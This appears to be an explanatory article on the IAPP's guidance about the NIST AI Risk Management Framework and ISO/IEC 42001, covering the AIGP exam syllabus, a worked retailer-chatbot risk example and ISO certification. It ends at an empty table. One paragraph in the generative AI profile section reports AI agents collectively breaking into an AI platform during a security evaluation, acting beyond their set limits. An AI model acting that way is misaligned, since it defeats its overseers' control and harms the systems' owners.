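# The IAPP's Guidance on the NIST AI Risk Management Framework and ISO/IEC 42001

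## The two frameworks and what the IAPP publishes on them

AI governance is the work of deciding how an organization may build and use artificial intelligence, and checking that its staff follow those decisions. Many of the people who do this work came from data privacy. The International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP), founded in 2000, now offers training and exams in both fields. Its AI material covers, among other topics, two documents that an organization can adopt as a guide: the AI Risk Management Framework (NIST AI RMF) from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, and the international standard ISO/IEC 42001.

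Neither document is a law. A framework is advice that sets out goals and ways to reach them, and an organization adopts the parts that suit it. A standard is an agreed document from a recognized standards body. Some standards contain requirements worded so that an auditor can judge whether an organization meets them. Certification is an outside body's written finding, after such an audit, that the organization meets the requirements. A law applies whether or not a company has agreed to it, so a company that breaks the EU AI Act, the European Union's 2024 law on AI, risks a fine. Frameworks and standards are voluntary, although a large customer can make a standard compulsory in practice by writing it into a contract.

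### The NIST AI RMF and ISO/IEC 42001

NIST is an agency of the US Department of Commerce with no power to regulate AI companies, so its framework is voluntary. It published the NIST AI RMF in January 2023, after 18 months of work with more than 240 organizations from industry, academia, civil society and government, according to NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* page. The framework's core groups desirable outcomes under four functions (govern, map, measure and manage), and a companion Playbook suggests actions for each. In July 2024 NIST added a profile that applies the framework to generative AI. All of these documents are free, and NIST doesn't certify anyone against them. The online edition of NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) carries a notice that a revision is in progress. In July 2025 the White House told NIST to remove the framework's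 references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion.

The International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission published ISO/IEC 42001 in December 2023. They work through national standards organizations and have no legislative power, so they cannot require companies to use it. The standard sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, roles, processes and records an organization uses to direct and check its work with AI. An organization buys the text, builds the system and can then pay an independent certification body to audit it. The certificate covers the management system and does not establish that any particular AI model is safe or accurate.

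### The IAPP and its interests

The IAPP calls itself not-for-profit and "policy neutral", meaning that it takes no side on what the law should be, and reports members in 155 countries. It does, however, sell products and services. For tax purposes it is a business league, the category that includes chambers of commerce. ProPublica's *International Association Of Privacy Professionals* page, which draws on its tax filings, puts its revenue at $71.3 million in 2024, up from $28.8 million in 2017. In 2024 it received no donations, and 89.4% of its revenue came from program services, the heading for what a nonprofit earns from its own activities. The filings' program services figure does not separate AI from privacy.

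The IAPP's prices give a better idea of what one customer is worth to it. Its AI credential is the Artificial Intelligence Governance Professional, or AIGP. The store page for the official textbook, IAPP's *AI Governance*, lists the printed book at $95, an online course at $1,195 and the exam at $799, or $2,089 in total. Candidates don't have to buy the course, and the IAPP says in its description of the *AIGP Certification Exam* that taking the course does not guarantee a pass. Those who pass must either pay $250 for two years' maintenance or join the association for $295 a year, and must earn continuing-education credits to keep the credential active.

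With this kind of income, the IAPP benefits when employers believe that AI governance takes trained specialists. Claims about the need for credentials therefore call for more care, including the IAPP's own claim to offer "the only globally trusted credentials in our fields". This incentive is no reason to distrust its account of what the NIST AI RMF contains, which anyone can check against the free original.

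### Whose view a reader gets

Not all the opinions on the IAPP's website are the association's own. Its news pages include contributed articles, often by practising lawyers, consultants and company staff. For example, an October 2026 column by Kris Klein in *Notes from the IAPP Canada* is labelled "Opinion". According to an editor's note, the IAPP publishes such pieces so that members can hear a broad spectrum of views. Klein is the IAPP's country leader for Canada and also a partner at the firm nNovation, so even someone with an IAPP title can write as a contributor. When a contributed article recommends a way to combine the NIST AI RMF with ISO/IEC 42001, the advice is its author's. Guests on the podcast also speak for themselves.

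Reports and resource articles by the IAPP's own staff come closer to the association's own view, but many are for members only. The IAPP lists benchmarking reports, tools and a large content library as membership benefits, while contributed news articles are generally open to all. Non-members can therefore read plenty of opinion about the two frameworks for free, but may have to pay for the survey data or templates.

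The most official document is the body of knowledge, the public syllabus for the AIGP exam, which also gives the range of questions for each subject. The IAPP's *AIGP Exam Development Board*, whose members work for companies such as Kainos and Omnicom, writes the exam content and oversees the syllabus. Industry has been involved from the start. IBM staff commented on drafts of the first version, released in 2023, when IBM's chief privacy and trust officer, Christina Montgomery, sat on the association's AI advisory board. The IAPP's *AI governance* page lists the current advisory board, which includes lawyers from OpenAI, Adobe and Oracle and the chief executive of Credo AI, which sells AI governance software. The board also has professors from Oxford and Brown and a Singaporean data protection commissioner. The syllabus is therefore likely to reflect what practitioners in large organizations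 already do. Small firms and people affected by AI decisions have fewer obvious representatives.

### How much of the exam concerns the frameworks

Version 2 of the syllabus condensed seven subject areas, or domains, into four. The IAPP's *AIGP Body of Knowledge and Exam Blueprint* (2025), version 2.0.1, in effect from 3 February 2025, allots 16–20 questions to the foundations of AI governance, 19–23 to laws, standards and frameworks, 21–25 to governing AI development, and 21–25 to governing AI deployment and use. Each domain is divided into competences. A single competence, on the main industry standards and tools, covers the NIST AI RMF, ISO/IEC 42001, the AI principles of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), and ISO/IEC 22989, a standard on AI concepts and terminology.

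Version 2.1 has applied since 2 February 2026. Its changes to the two competences that bear most on the frameworks are small:

| Competence | Version 2.0.1 (February 2025) | Version 2.1 (February 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Industry standards and tools | 4–6 questions; includes NIST's ARIA program | 3–5 questions; ARIA gone, ISO/IEC 42005 added |
| AI-specific law | 5–7 questions; the EU AI Act only | 6–8 questions; the EU AI Act and other AI laws |

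ARIA (Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI), a NIST program for testing how AI systems behave in realistic use, stayed in the syllabus for a year. The IAPP's *Q1 2025 Annual Updates* had listed it among the new topics for February 2025. Its replacement, ISO/IEC 42005, is more closely linked to daily work. It gives guidance on impact assessments, which document how an AI system could affect individuals, groups and society, and the syllabus already expected candidates to be able to perform or review one. The IAPP had left individual US state laws out of version 2.0.1 because they were "currently piecemeal" and could swamp the rest of the exam. A year later, it widened the competence to cover other AI legislation that had since passed, according to its exam page, *Artificial Intelligence Governance Professional*. The exam gained one question on law and lost one on the frameworks, a modest shift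 toward binding law that doesn't suggest the IAPP thinks the frameworks matter less.

These figures are best left as counts, because the total needed to convert a range such as "3–5 questions" into a percentage is uncertain. The exam has 100 questions, but the four domain ranges in version 2.0.1 add up to only 77–93. The ranges probably cover only scored questions, since 15 of the 100 do not count toward the score and the remaining 85 is exactly midway between 77 and 93.

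Neither version names the generative AI profile, although NIST had published it six months before version 2.0.1 took effect. The omission fits the association's stated policy of keeping to frameworks that have global acceptance or serve as the foundation for newer ones. The syllabus does mention generative AI elsewhere, for instance in a line on the differences between classic and generative models. But a candidate who studies only the listed documents will not read the one in which NIST deals with generative AI directly.

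A 2027 syllabus does not seem to be out as of early December 2026. The IAPP reviews the syllabus every year, typically replaces 10–15% of the questions on each form of the exam, and promises candidates at least 90 days' notice of new content. If it updates in early February as usual, notice of any new content was due by early November. Anyone taking the exam in 2027 may still want to check the exam page before studying.

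### What a candidate must know, and what a pass proves

The verbs in the syllabus indicate how hard the questions will be. They follow Bloom's taxonomy, which has six levels of learning, from remembering facts to creating original work. For both frameworks the verb is "understand", the second level, at which a person can explain, describe and classify ideas. The syllabus is more specific about the NIST AI RMF, listing its functions, categories and subcategories, and the Playbook. It lists ISO/IEC 42001 only by number, as one of the "core ISO AI standards". So a candidate should be able to explain the purpose of the map function, or recognize that ISO/IEC 42001 concerns a management system while ISO/IEC 22989 supplies vocabulary. This part of the syllabus does not require candidates to draft a policy that would satisfy an auditor.

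The recommended study time also suggests little depth. The IAPP's *AIGP Study Guide* (2026) recommends at least 30 hours of preparation. The syllabus has 13 competences, so an even split of 30 hours would leave a little over two hours for all the standards together. Each correct answer earns one point, and a candidate who got every question in the standards competence wrong would lose at most five points.

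The count understates the overlap between the exam and the frameworks. The two domains on development and deployment include many tasks that an organization would carry out under either framework, such as assessing impacts, monitoring continuously, recording incidents and reviewing vendors' terms. Their verbs are also more demanding ("perform", "apply", "document"), and together they account for 42–50 questions. Someone who has prepared well for these domains knows much of what the frameworks cover, though perhaps not where to find it in either document.

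It is harder to tell from the result whether that person can do the work. All the questions are multiple choice, and some are based on case studies. One sample question in the study guide is about the primary purpose of an AI impact assessment, and the right answer is to understand the potential benefits and harms of a system. Conducting an assessment requires much more than picking that answer, since someone has to decide which groups of people to consider and get straight answers from the engineers. The IAPP says its questions are mostly at the levels of remembering, understanding, applying and analyzing. Setting up a risk process or a management system also requires the top two levels, evaluating and creating.

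The IAPP's recent research suggests a further limit, which is that AI governance involves many kinds of work. *AI Governance Skills Framework*, a September 2026 article by Ashley Casovan, director of the IAPP's AI Governance Center, sets out to define who does this work and sorts it into eight types: policy, governance, technical, product, ethics, risk, legal and assurance. Casovan drew on the association's surveys and on job advertisements from January to July 2026, and concludes that the work "is not limited to one person or role". A lawyer and an engineer can pass the same exam and be useful at different stages of putting a framework into practice, but neither could do the whole job alone.

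The IAPP's exam page presents the AIGP credential as proof that a person can ensure safety and trust in the development and deployment of AI, while one passage in its study guide describes it as showing "a fundamental understanding" of AI governance. The exam's format supports the second description much better. An employer who wants someone to put the NIST AI RMF or ISO/IEC 42001 into practice would learn more from a risk assessment the applicant had written, or an audit they had been through, than from the credential.

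## Assessing and managing AI risk with the NIST framework

NIST defines risk as a combination of how likely an event is and how much harm it would do. By that definition, a chatbot that often misstates a shop's opening hours may pose less risk than one that occasionally gives wrong advice about medicines. To help organizations find and reduce such risks, NIST divides its framework's four functions into 19 categories and 72 subcategories. Each subcategory describes a goal, such as having a way to keep an inventory of the organization's AI systems. NIST says the subcategories are not a checklist.

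The govern function comes first because the other functions depend on its rules and roles. Most organizations would then map, and then measure or manage, returning to earlier functions as the system or its use changes. Staff who don't know how to achieve a subcategory can look it up in the online Playbook and choose the suggestions that suit them.

An invented example helps show what each function involves. A retailer wants a chatbot to answer customers' questions about deliveries, returns and refunds, and buys a language model from an AI company to run it. The AI company is the provider because it develops the model, and the retailer is the deployer because it uses the model.

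### Govern: setting rules and responsibilities

The Govern function produces written policies, an inventory of AI systems, named roles, staff training and plans for retiring systems safely. It also covers suppliers, including what to do if a supplier's system fails. Senior managers and the board do much of this work, with help from lawyers and procurement staff, and one subcategory makes executives responsible for decisions about AI risk. The retailer would decide who can approve a chatbot, what tests must come before launch, and what information the provider must supply under the contract.

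The organization must also decide how much risk it will bear to achieve its aims, which NIST calls its risk tolerance. NIST does not prescribe a tolerance, so both a hospital and a games company can use the framework, but a careless organization can set a lax tolerance and still follow every step. NIST acknowledges that using the framework will not by itself create the right incentives, and that good risk management needs commitment from senior leaders.

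### Map: describing the system and its possible harms

In the Map function, staff describe one system's purpose, setting and users, the laws that apply, the limits of the system's knowledge and how people will oversee it. They also list its possible benefits and harms and estimate the likelihood and size of each. Product managers, subject specialists and impact assessors usually contribute, and NIST encourages them to consult people outside the team, including those the system could affect. They should then know enough to make a first decision on whether to go ahead.

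At the retailer, the product manager writes that the chatbot will explain the refund policy but won't approve refunds. Customer-service staff point out which questions are hardest. The managers set a tolerance of no more than 2% wrong answers. They also have to define "wrong", since an answer can be accurate but leave out the deadline for a return.

Buying the model makes mapping harder because the retailer can't see everything the provider did in training and testing. NIST warns that a developer may not be open about how it measured risk, and may measure it differently from the organization using the system.

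### Measure: testing the system

The Measure function produces test methods, results and a record of the risks that the organization cannot measure. Thirteen of its 22 subcategories cover evaluating the system itself, including its reliability, safety, security, privacy and fairness. Ideally, the people who check a system did not build it. NIST wants systems tested before launch and regularly afterwards, and says results should include measures of uncertainty.

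The retailer's testers put 400 questions to the chatbot and find 12 wrong answers, or 3%. This is above the 2% tolerance, but 400 questions are only a sample of what customers might ask. The 95% confidence interval, a range of error rates reasonably compatible with the result, runs from about 1.7% to 5.2% (using the Wilson method, a standard formula for proportions). The chatbot could therefore meet the tolerance, or it could make more than twice as many errors as the retailer allows.

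The evidence leans toward a breach, but not strongly enough to rule out bad luck. If the true error rate were exactly 2%, a test of this size would still produce 12 or more wrong answers about 11% of the time.

A larger test could show whether the chatbot's error rate exceeds the tolerance. If the testers asked 2,000 questions and again found 3% of the answers wrong, the interval would narrow to about 2.3% to 3.8%, all of it above the tolerance. Showing that a chatbot meets the tolerance can be harder. With 400 questions, the whole interval falls below 2% only if two or fewer answers are wrong. Even a chatbot with a true error rate of 1% would get more than two wrong about three times in four.

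The interval accounts only for chance in the choice of questions. It assumes that the questions resemble a random sample of real ones and that the testers marked the answers correctly. If staff made up the questions, the chatbot might do much worse with real customers. NIST says that risks measured in a laboratory can differ from those in real use, and that there is no consensus on robust ways to measure AI risk. An overall error rate also does not measure how much harm each error does. Twelve wrong delivery estimates do less harm than twelve wrong answers that lead customers to believe they cannot get a refund.

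### Manage: deciding what to do

The Manage function produces a decision on whether to proceed, a ranking of the risks, a response to each serious risk and a plan for monitoring. Executives or product owners make the decision, and operations staff do much of the remaining work.

The retailer needs a rule for interpreting an inconclusive test, and the framework doesn't supply one. The chatbot fails if the testers must show that its error rate is below 2%, but passes if only clear evidence of a higher rate can stop a launch. Managers should choose the rule before they see the result, or they will be tempted to pick whichever suits the launch date. The stricter rule makes more sense where a wrong answer could cost customers money.

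The retailer could also test more before deciding. Otherwise NIST names four possible responses to a risk:

- **Mitigate:** The retailer could send refund questions to human staff, or connect the chatbot to the current returns policy. It would then need a new test, because the old result describes a different system.
- **Transfer:** A contract could make the provider bear some of the cost of errors, although customers would still get wrong answers.
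- **Avoid:** The retailer could drop the project or limit the chatbot to delivery questions.
- **Accept:** An executive could approve the launch as it is, and record the reasons and the remaining risk.

A small launch with close monitoring would combine some of these. In any case, the retailer needs a way for customers to report errors and reach a person, and a named employee who can switch the chatbot off. If the retailer later wants the chatbot to approve refunds, staff should return to the map function, since the possible harms will have changed.

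### The generative AI profile

The main framework covers all kinds of AI. For a chatbot, the retailer would also use NIST's generative AI profile, *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), numbered AI 600-1. The profile lists 12 risks that generative AI creates or makes worse.

Five of the risks concern what a model produces: confident falsehoods (which NIST calls confabulation), dangerous or hateful content, obscene or abusive content, biased or overly uniform output, and material that spreads misinformation or blurs fact and opinion. Another four are assistance with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, threats to information security, leaks of personal data, and breaches of intellectual property. The list also includes environmental impacts, people's over-reliance on AI systems or emotional attachment to them, and supplier components that an organization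 cannot properly trace or check. Confabulation and supplier components are probably the most pressing for the retailer.

NIST attaches its suggested actions to the framework's subcategories, and each action has an identifier. GV-1.3-002, for instance, is the second action under subcategory 1.3 of govern. Labels show which of the 12 risks an action addresses. The retailer could use these five:

| Action | What NIST suggests | What the retailer could do |
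|---|---|---|
| GV-1.3-002 | Set minimum thresholds for approving deployment | Fix the 2% limit, and the rule for inconclusive tests |
| MS-2.5-001 | Don't generalize from narrow or anecdotal tests | Draw test questions from real customer enquiries |
| MS-2.13-001 | Estimate the error in the measurements themselves | Report the interval, and have two people mark the same answers |
| MG-2.4-004 | Set criteria for deactivating a system | Decide in advance what error rate will take the chatbot offline |
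| MG-3.1-003 | Reassess bought-in models after adapting them or for untested uses | Test again after connecting the chatbot to the returns policy |

The profile's tables contain 212 actions, though secondary sources disagree on the number: 58 under govern, 39 under map, 72 under measure and 43 under manage. They cover 49 of the 72 subcategories, because NIST concentrated on governance, testing before deployment, tracing the origin of content, and disclosing incidents. The 23 subcategories without actions include setting a risk tolerance, monitoring a system's behavior in production and making the final decision to proceed. Actions elsewhere in the profile touch on these subjects, but an organization still needs the main framework and the Playbook, and NIST recommends using all three together.

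The profile also covers only risks for which there was empirical evidence in July 2024, and leaves out "speculative risks" from more advanced future systems. This was a reasonable way to keep the list grounded, but some evidence of the omitted risks has since emerged. In July 2026, about 700 OpenAI agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision) joined in breaking into the AI platform Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation, according to the evaluator METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026). The profile mentions autonomous agents in a list of security threats, but its 12 risks don't include an organization's own system acting outside the limits set for it. An organization that deploys agents should add that risk itself.

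### How the IAPP presents the framework

The IAPP's *AI Governance in Practice Report 2024*, written with FTI Consulting, simplifies NIST's account of an AI system's life cycle to four stages (Casovan, Jones and Chaudhry, 2024). In planning, an organization documents the system's purpose and prepares for legal compliance. In design, it checks the quality of the data it gathers. In development, it chooses an algorithm, then trains and tests the model. Deployment begins with a pilot and ends with monitoring.

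The shorter, four-stage version is easier to remember, but it suits a company that builds AI better than one that buys it. The provider did most of the data gathering and training for the retailer's model. The retailer's own work comes mainly at the start and the end, which the four stages cover in less detail than NIST does. They give monitoring a single line under deployment, whereas NIST treats operation and monitoring as a separate phase. This matters because earlier IAPP research, cited in *AI Governance in Practice Report 2024*, found that more than 70% of organizations relied at least somewhat on AI from third parties.

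The IAPP and FTI Consulting also divide governance into three levels. The enterprise level covers strategy, roles and policies. At the product level, an organization assesses impacts, writes technical documentation and investigates suppliers. The operational level includes monitoring performance, handling incidents, training staff and making sure people can oversee the system. These levels help a company decide which part of it should do what, a question the four functions leave fairly open.

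*AI Governance in Practice Report 2024* places risk controls based on NIST and ISO standards at the product level. This is sensible, but the NIST AI RMF covers more than product controls. Most of its govern function belongs at the enterprise level, and much of its manage function is operational. A product team that treated the framework as its own list of controls could test well and still have nobody with the authority to stop a launch.

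On an IAPP podcast, editorial director Jedidiah Bracy interviewed Reva Schwartz, then NIST's principal investigator for AI bias, about the newly released framework and how organizations should approach it. Schwartz later contributed to NIST's generative AI profile.

### What organizations do in practice

An IAPP survey suggests that many organizations have started this work but find it hard to measure. *AI Governance Profession Report 2025* (Fuelle and Sentinella, 2025), published jointly by the IAPP and the software company Credo AI, draws on answers from more than 670 people in 45 countries and territories. The IAPP ran the survey in spring 2024, before NIST published the generative AI profile. Of the organizations surveyed, 77% were working on AI governance, with the share near 90% among those already using AI and 30% among those that were not.

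These figures probably overstate how common AI governance work is. People who answer an IAPP survey are likely to work where governance already gets some attention, and only 8% were at organizations with fewer than 100 employees. "Working on AI governance" could mean anything from drafting a first policy to running a full risk process, so the 77% doesn't measure how many organizations follow the NIST AI RMF.

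When the survey asked about difficulties in reporting on AI governance, 61% named a lack of tangible metrics, the most common answer. This problem differs from the retailer's, because a company may know its chatbot's error rate and still have no way to show its board whether its governance is working. NIST offers little help here, since in 2023 it left evaluations of the framework's own effectiveness to future work. Fuelle and Sentinella also found that 64% of respondents considered their AI governance budget insufficient. A small budget can leave a company with inconclusive results, because testing 2,000 questions instead of 400 takes more staff time.

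Two case studies in the *AI Governance Profession Report 2025* show different ways to focus limited effort. At Mastercard, a small central team screens AI projects from every department and concentrates on those that use personal information or could affect people, society or the company's reputation. It calls in other experts, such as an intellectual property lawyer, as needed. Potentially high-risk projects go to a council of senior leaders co-chaired by the chief privacy officer and the chief AI and data officer.

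Boston Consulting Group (BCG) catalogs all its internal and client projects in one tool, and staff make an initial risk assessment before a project starts. If the project goes ahead, they carry out a full impact assessment covering business, technical, security, data protection, legal and ethical risks. A council of senior executives reviews and gives guidance on all high-risk uses. BCG defines these more broadly than the law does, including, for example, uses that may involve children. According to the report, which was co-published by a company that sells such tools, BCG built its own after finding that no commercial product met its needs.

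Mastercard's approach probably takes less work per project, but if the team misjudges a project as low risk at the first screening, the experts may never see it. BCG's method should catch more of these mistakes and leaves a record that staff can update as risks change, but every project takes more work, and few small companies could afford to build the tool it needs. The retailer, with one chatbot, could get much of the benefit from a spreadsheet. Both accounts rely on the companies' cooperation with the report, and neither includes figures on how many projects the process changed or stopped. They are useful descriptions of how to organize the work, but they are not evidence that either method reduces harm.

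### Where the revision stands

Version 1.0 of the NIST AI RMF remains current, since the revision was still unfinished in August 2026, according to NIST's online resource center. NIST had planned a formal review by 2028, but White House instructions in July 2025 brought changes forward. The order to remove references to diversity, equity and inclusion directly affects one of the six govern categories, which has those words in its title. Organizations that file records under NIST's subcategory numbers should note which version they used, in case the numbering changes.

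NIST has also moved the framework on its website, where the *Super intelligence* page (2017), last modified on 30 September 2026, now lists it. The day before, an executive order had directed federal agencies to use that term for all AI, as the law firm Arnold & Porter explained in *What's In A Name?* (November 2026). The NIST page also lists the planned profile for critical infrastructure, but only as a concept note, an outline that comes before a draft. For now, operators of power grids and water systems have to adapt the general framework themselves.

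## Building and certifying an ISO/IEC 42001 management system

An organization can earn a certificate for ISO/IEC 42001, but not for the NIST AI RMF. Suppose some smaller shops want to use the retailer's chatbot on their own websites, and the largest of them asks for the certificate before signing a contract. The retailer would have to meet the standard's requirements and pass an audit.

The IAPP's introduction to the standard, *ISO standard offers AI Management System template* (June 2024), summarizes the requirements and suggests which organizations they suit. Henry Davies, who wrote it, was then a data protection lead at Likewize and a member of the IAPP's Certification Advisory Board. The full text of the standard, which the Bureau of Indian Standards' *IS/ISO/IEC 42001* (2024) reproduces without changes, also specifies the records that each clause requires.

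### The seven clauses

Clauses 4 to 10 contain the requirements, and an organization that wants a certificate must meet all of them.

| Clause | What the retailer must do | What an auditor would ask to see |
|---|---|---|
| 4. Context | Identify its role, the laws and expectations that affect its AI work, and the boundaries of the management system | The written scope |
| 5. Leadership | Have top management issue an AI policy and assign responsibilities | The policy, and signs that staff know who is responsible |
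| 6. Planning | Set objectives and risk criteria; design processes for assessing risks, treating them and assessing impacts | The objectives, the processes, the list of chosen controls and the approved treatment plan |
| 7. Support | Provide people and money, check that staff are competent, and keep documents under control | Training records and qualifications |
| 8. Operation | Carry out the planned assessments and treatments | The results of every one |
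| 9. Performance evaluation | Monitor the management system, audit it internally and have top management review it | Monitoring results, audit reports and review decisions |
| 10. Improvement | Correct failures to meet the requirements, and deal with their causes | A record of each failure, the response and the result |

Deciding on a role is difficult because an organization can have more than one. The retailer is a customer of the company that developed the model, but it would also become a provider to the smaller shops, so more of the standard would apply to it. Clause 4 also requires every organization to determine whether climate change is a relevant issue, a requirement that Davies's summary leaves out.

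Planning probably takes the most thought. The retailer first sets criteria for separating acceptable from unacceptable risks, which could include its 2% tolerance for wrong answers. Staff then estimate how likely each risk is and how it would affect the company, individuals and society. They compare the results with the criteria, rank the risks and choose controls. Designated managers must approve the plan and accept whatever risk remains. Repeated assessments must give consistent and comparable results, so the retailer can't leave each tester to decide what counts as a "wrong" answer.

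Clause 6 requires a method for assessments and clause 8 requires proof that people used it, so a company with an excellent template but no completed assessments would fail the audit. Under clause 9, the organization chooses what to monitor, as Davies points out, but it must select internal auditors who can be objective, so a small company may have to hire someone from outside.

### The controls

A control is a measure, such as a policy or a test, that changes a risk. Annex A of the standard lists 38 controls in nine groups.

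| Group | Controls | An example for the retailer |
|---|---|---|
| AI policies | 3 | Review the AI policy at planned intervals |
| Internal organization | 2 | Give staff a way to report concerns |
| Resources | 5 | Record the data, tools, computing and people the chatbot depends on |
| Impact assessment | 4 | Assess effects on customers and on society |
| System life cycle | 9 | Document tests, plan the launch and keep event logs |
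| Data | 5 | Set quality requirements for the text of the returns policy |
| Information for interested parties | 4 | Let customers report harm |
| Use of AI systems | 3 | Keep the chatbot to its intended purpose |
| Suppliers and customers | 3 | Divide responsibilities between the model's developer, the retailer and the shops |

Davies describes most of the groups as things organizations "must" do, but an organization can leave out a control it doesn't need, or add its own. It must justify each choice in a document called the statement of applicability. The retailer might write this entry:

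> We exclude control A.7.2 (data for development and enhancement of AI system) because we buy the chatbot's model and do not train it. Our risk assessment of 3 March found no risk that this control would reduce, and no law or contract obliges us to apply it. The chatbot reads our returns policy, so we apply control A.7.4 (data quality) to that text. We will review this exclusion before using customer conversations for training.

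An auditor might still object that connecting the chatbot to the returns policy "enhances" the chatbot, which would make A.7.2 applicable. But the entry gives specific reasons that the auditor can check, which "not applicable" alone would not.

### How Davies's judgements hold up

Davies finds the standard "light on detail" and thinks it will suit organizations developing their own frameworks better than those looking for a complete template. That description fits the seven clauses, which don't set an error rate or specify a test, but it fits Annex B less well. Davies doesn't discuss this annex, which has 25 pages of guidance on the controls. For a staff reporting channel, for example, it recommends confidentiality or anonymity, investigators with suitable powers, and protection from reprisals. However, an organization can replace this guidance with its own methods without explaining why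 in the statement of applicability, so a certificate doesn't prove that its holder followed Annex B.

Davies also says the standard sets no guiding principles for the use of AI. ISO's online summary, however, lists fairness, inclusivity and the avoidance of bias among the core components. The standard itself is closer to Davies's account. It recommends that an AI policy include principles but lets the organization choose them, and Annex C lists fairness as one of 11 possible objectives.

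The standard is "jurisdiction neutral", in Davies's words, so it might suit a multinational that wants one framework for the whole group. India adopted the text without changes, which supports this. The AI policy must still include a commitment to meet applicable requirements, and each impact assessment must take account of the jurisdictions where the system runs. A multinational could use the same processes everywhere but would need separate legal advice for each country.

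Davies expects people who know ISO/IEC 27001, the information security standard, to find the layout of ISO/IEC 42001 familiar. ISO's management standards share clause numbers, titles and much of their wording, so a company that holds an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate can extend its internal audits, management reviews and document controls to AI. It would still have to add an assessment of AI's impacts on individuals and society.

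ISO/IEC 42001 doesn't replace ISO/IEC 27001. In Infosecurity Magazine's *How ISO 42001 Strengthens AI Cybersecurity and Data Privacy*, Mark Thirlwell of BSI, the UK's national standards body, recommends using both because ISO/IEC 42001 lacks comprehensive guidance on security and privacy. BSI has a commercial interest in this advice because it sells certification to both, but Annex D of ISO/IEC 42001 also describes integration with other management standards as essential.

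### Merging AI and privacy impact assessments

Davies suggests integrating AI impact assessments with the privacy assessments many companies already carry out, because both examine effects on individuals. This would avoid asking engineers the same questions twice. IAPP's *The Intersection of Privacy and AI Governance* (2024) gives the idea some support, with a diagram that places impact assessments in the overlap between the two fields. The diagram puts "personal data only" on the privacy side.

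A merged assessment could miss harms for that reason. If the form begins by asking whether a project uses personal data, the assessment may stop there for projects that don't. A customer who isn't logged in might ask the chatbot how long they have to return a coat, get the wrong date and lose the refund without giving any personal data. An AI system that schedules forklift repairs could also contribute to an injury without using personal data.

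The standard lists eight areas of possible impact on individuals, one of which covers both privacy and security. The others include financial consequences, accessibility, and safety and health. Organizations must also consider effects on society, and the suggested topics include employment and elections. They may use specialist privacy assessments but should check whether these cover AI well enough. A combined privacy and AI assessment form can work if using AI is enough to trigger it, and if people outside the privacy team answer the questions on safety and financial consequences.

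ISO/IEC 42005, released in May 2025, adds guidance on how and when to assess an AI system's impacts and what to document (IEC, 2025). *Information technology — Artificial intelligence (AI) — AI system impact assessment* (ISO/IEC, 2025) covers the model, the people affected, the benefits and harms, and foreseeable misuse. It also covers the places and languages in which the system will operate, so the retailer might check whether the chatbot explains refunds as well in French as in English. Its annexes include a classification of harms and benefits, a worked example and, most useful for a company merging two forms, advice on aligning the assessment with others.

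An impact assessment is only part of managing risk. NIST's *Crosswalk ISO/IEC 42005* found no match in a draft of the impact assessment guidance for 8 of the NIST AI RMF's 19 categories, including all four under the Manage function. The published version has a section on measures to address harms, so NIST's table may understate what that version covers. Even with a thorough assessment, managers must still decide whether to launch.

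### Who issues certificates

ISO writes standards but doesn't certify organizations, so the retailer would hire a certification body, such as BSI or LRQA. The auditors usually read the retailer's documents first, then interview staff and sample records to see whether daily work matches them. Certification typically takes 6 to 12 months, according to Infosecurity Magazine. Certificates usually last three years, with yearly checks.

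Davies advises organizations to make sure their certification body is registered with the national accreditation body. Accreditation bodies, such as the Standards Council of Canada, check that certifiers are competent and impartial. Without accreditation, an organization would have to take the certifier's competence on trust. In mid-2025 Thirlwell of BSI warned that AI auditing could become "the wild west". BSI benefits if buyers prefer established certifiers, but the concern was reasonable. BSI began offering certification in January 2024, 18 months before ISO (2025) published ISO/IEC 42006, which sets requirements for bodies that audit AI management systems. Until then, auditors worked from a draft.

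Accredited certifiers have been slow to appear in some countries. *Pilot-First Pathway to AI Management Systems Accreditation Readiness* (Sartoretto, 2025) reports that MHM Advisory became Canada's first in 2025. *A Good Certification Group wins AI standard accreditation* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that the accreditation body for Australia and New Zealand had approved only four as of September 2026. Some certifiers hold several accreditations. BSI (2026) announced in March that it had added a North American accreditation to its British and Dutch ones.

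Buyers can look up a certificate in CertSearch, a global database from IAF, an association of accreditation bodies. A missing entry doesn't prove that a certificate is fake. In *No obligation to use the IAF CertSearch database*, Germany's accreditation body, DAkkS, says that the certifiers it accredits don't have to use the database and warns that publishing there may breach accreditation law. If a certificate isn't listed, buyers can ask the certifier directly.

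### What a certificate covers

Even an accredited certificate wouldn't show that the retailer's chatbot is safe, partly because the retailer sets its own risk criteria and its managers can accept the risks that remain. If the managers accepted wrong answers 10% of the time, recorded their reasons and tested the chatbot as planned, an auditor could find that the management system meets the standard. The auditor might read the test results but wouldn't normally repeat the tests.

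A certificate also applies only to the scope printed on it. The certificate held by the Danish company Auditdata (2026) covers the use of AI to support software development and product improvement, in consulting and in internal processes. It refers to a dated version of the statement of applicability, and it does not authorize the company to label its products as certified. A customer worried about an AI feature in Auditdata's software would have to ask whether the scope includes it. The statement of applicability could help answer such questions, and some companies, including SAP, publish theirs.

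The Canadian telecoms company TELUS shows how easily a certificate can seem to cover more than it does. In a case study, the *AI Governance Profession Report 2025* credits ISO itself with certifying the company's customer support tool as "privacy by design". TELUS's own announcement (2024) states more exactly that the tool was certified to the privacy-by-design standard ISO 31700-1 through the certification body MSECB, and that the accounting firm KPMG carried out the evaluation.

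That certificate covers privacy in one tool. It isn't an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, so it doesn't cover how TELUS governs the rest of its AI. It also doesn't show that the tool gives correct answers. TELUS describes separate tests for accuracy and robustness, in which some people attack a system and others work on its defenses. Those test results would matter more than the certificate to a customer with a question about a bill.

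### Reusing work done for NIST

If the retailer has followed the NIST AI RMF, it already has much of the evidence it needs. NIST has published a crosswalk, a table that matches its framework to ISO/IEC 42001, with at least one match for each of the 72 subcategories. Govern 1.3, for example, covers the process for deciding how much risk management a system needs, given the organization's risk tolerance. It maps to clauses 6.1.1 to 6.1.3, which cover risk criteria, risk assessment and risk treatment.

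| NIST subcategory | A match in ISO/IEC 42001 | What the retailer has | What it still needs |
|---|---|---|---|
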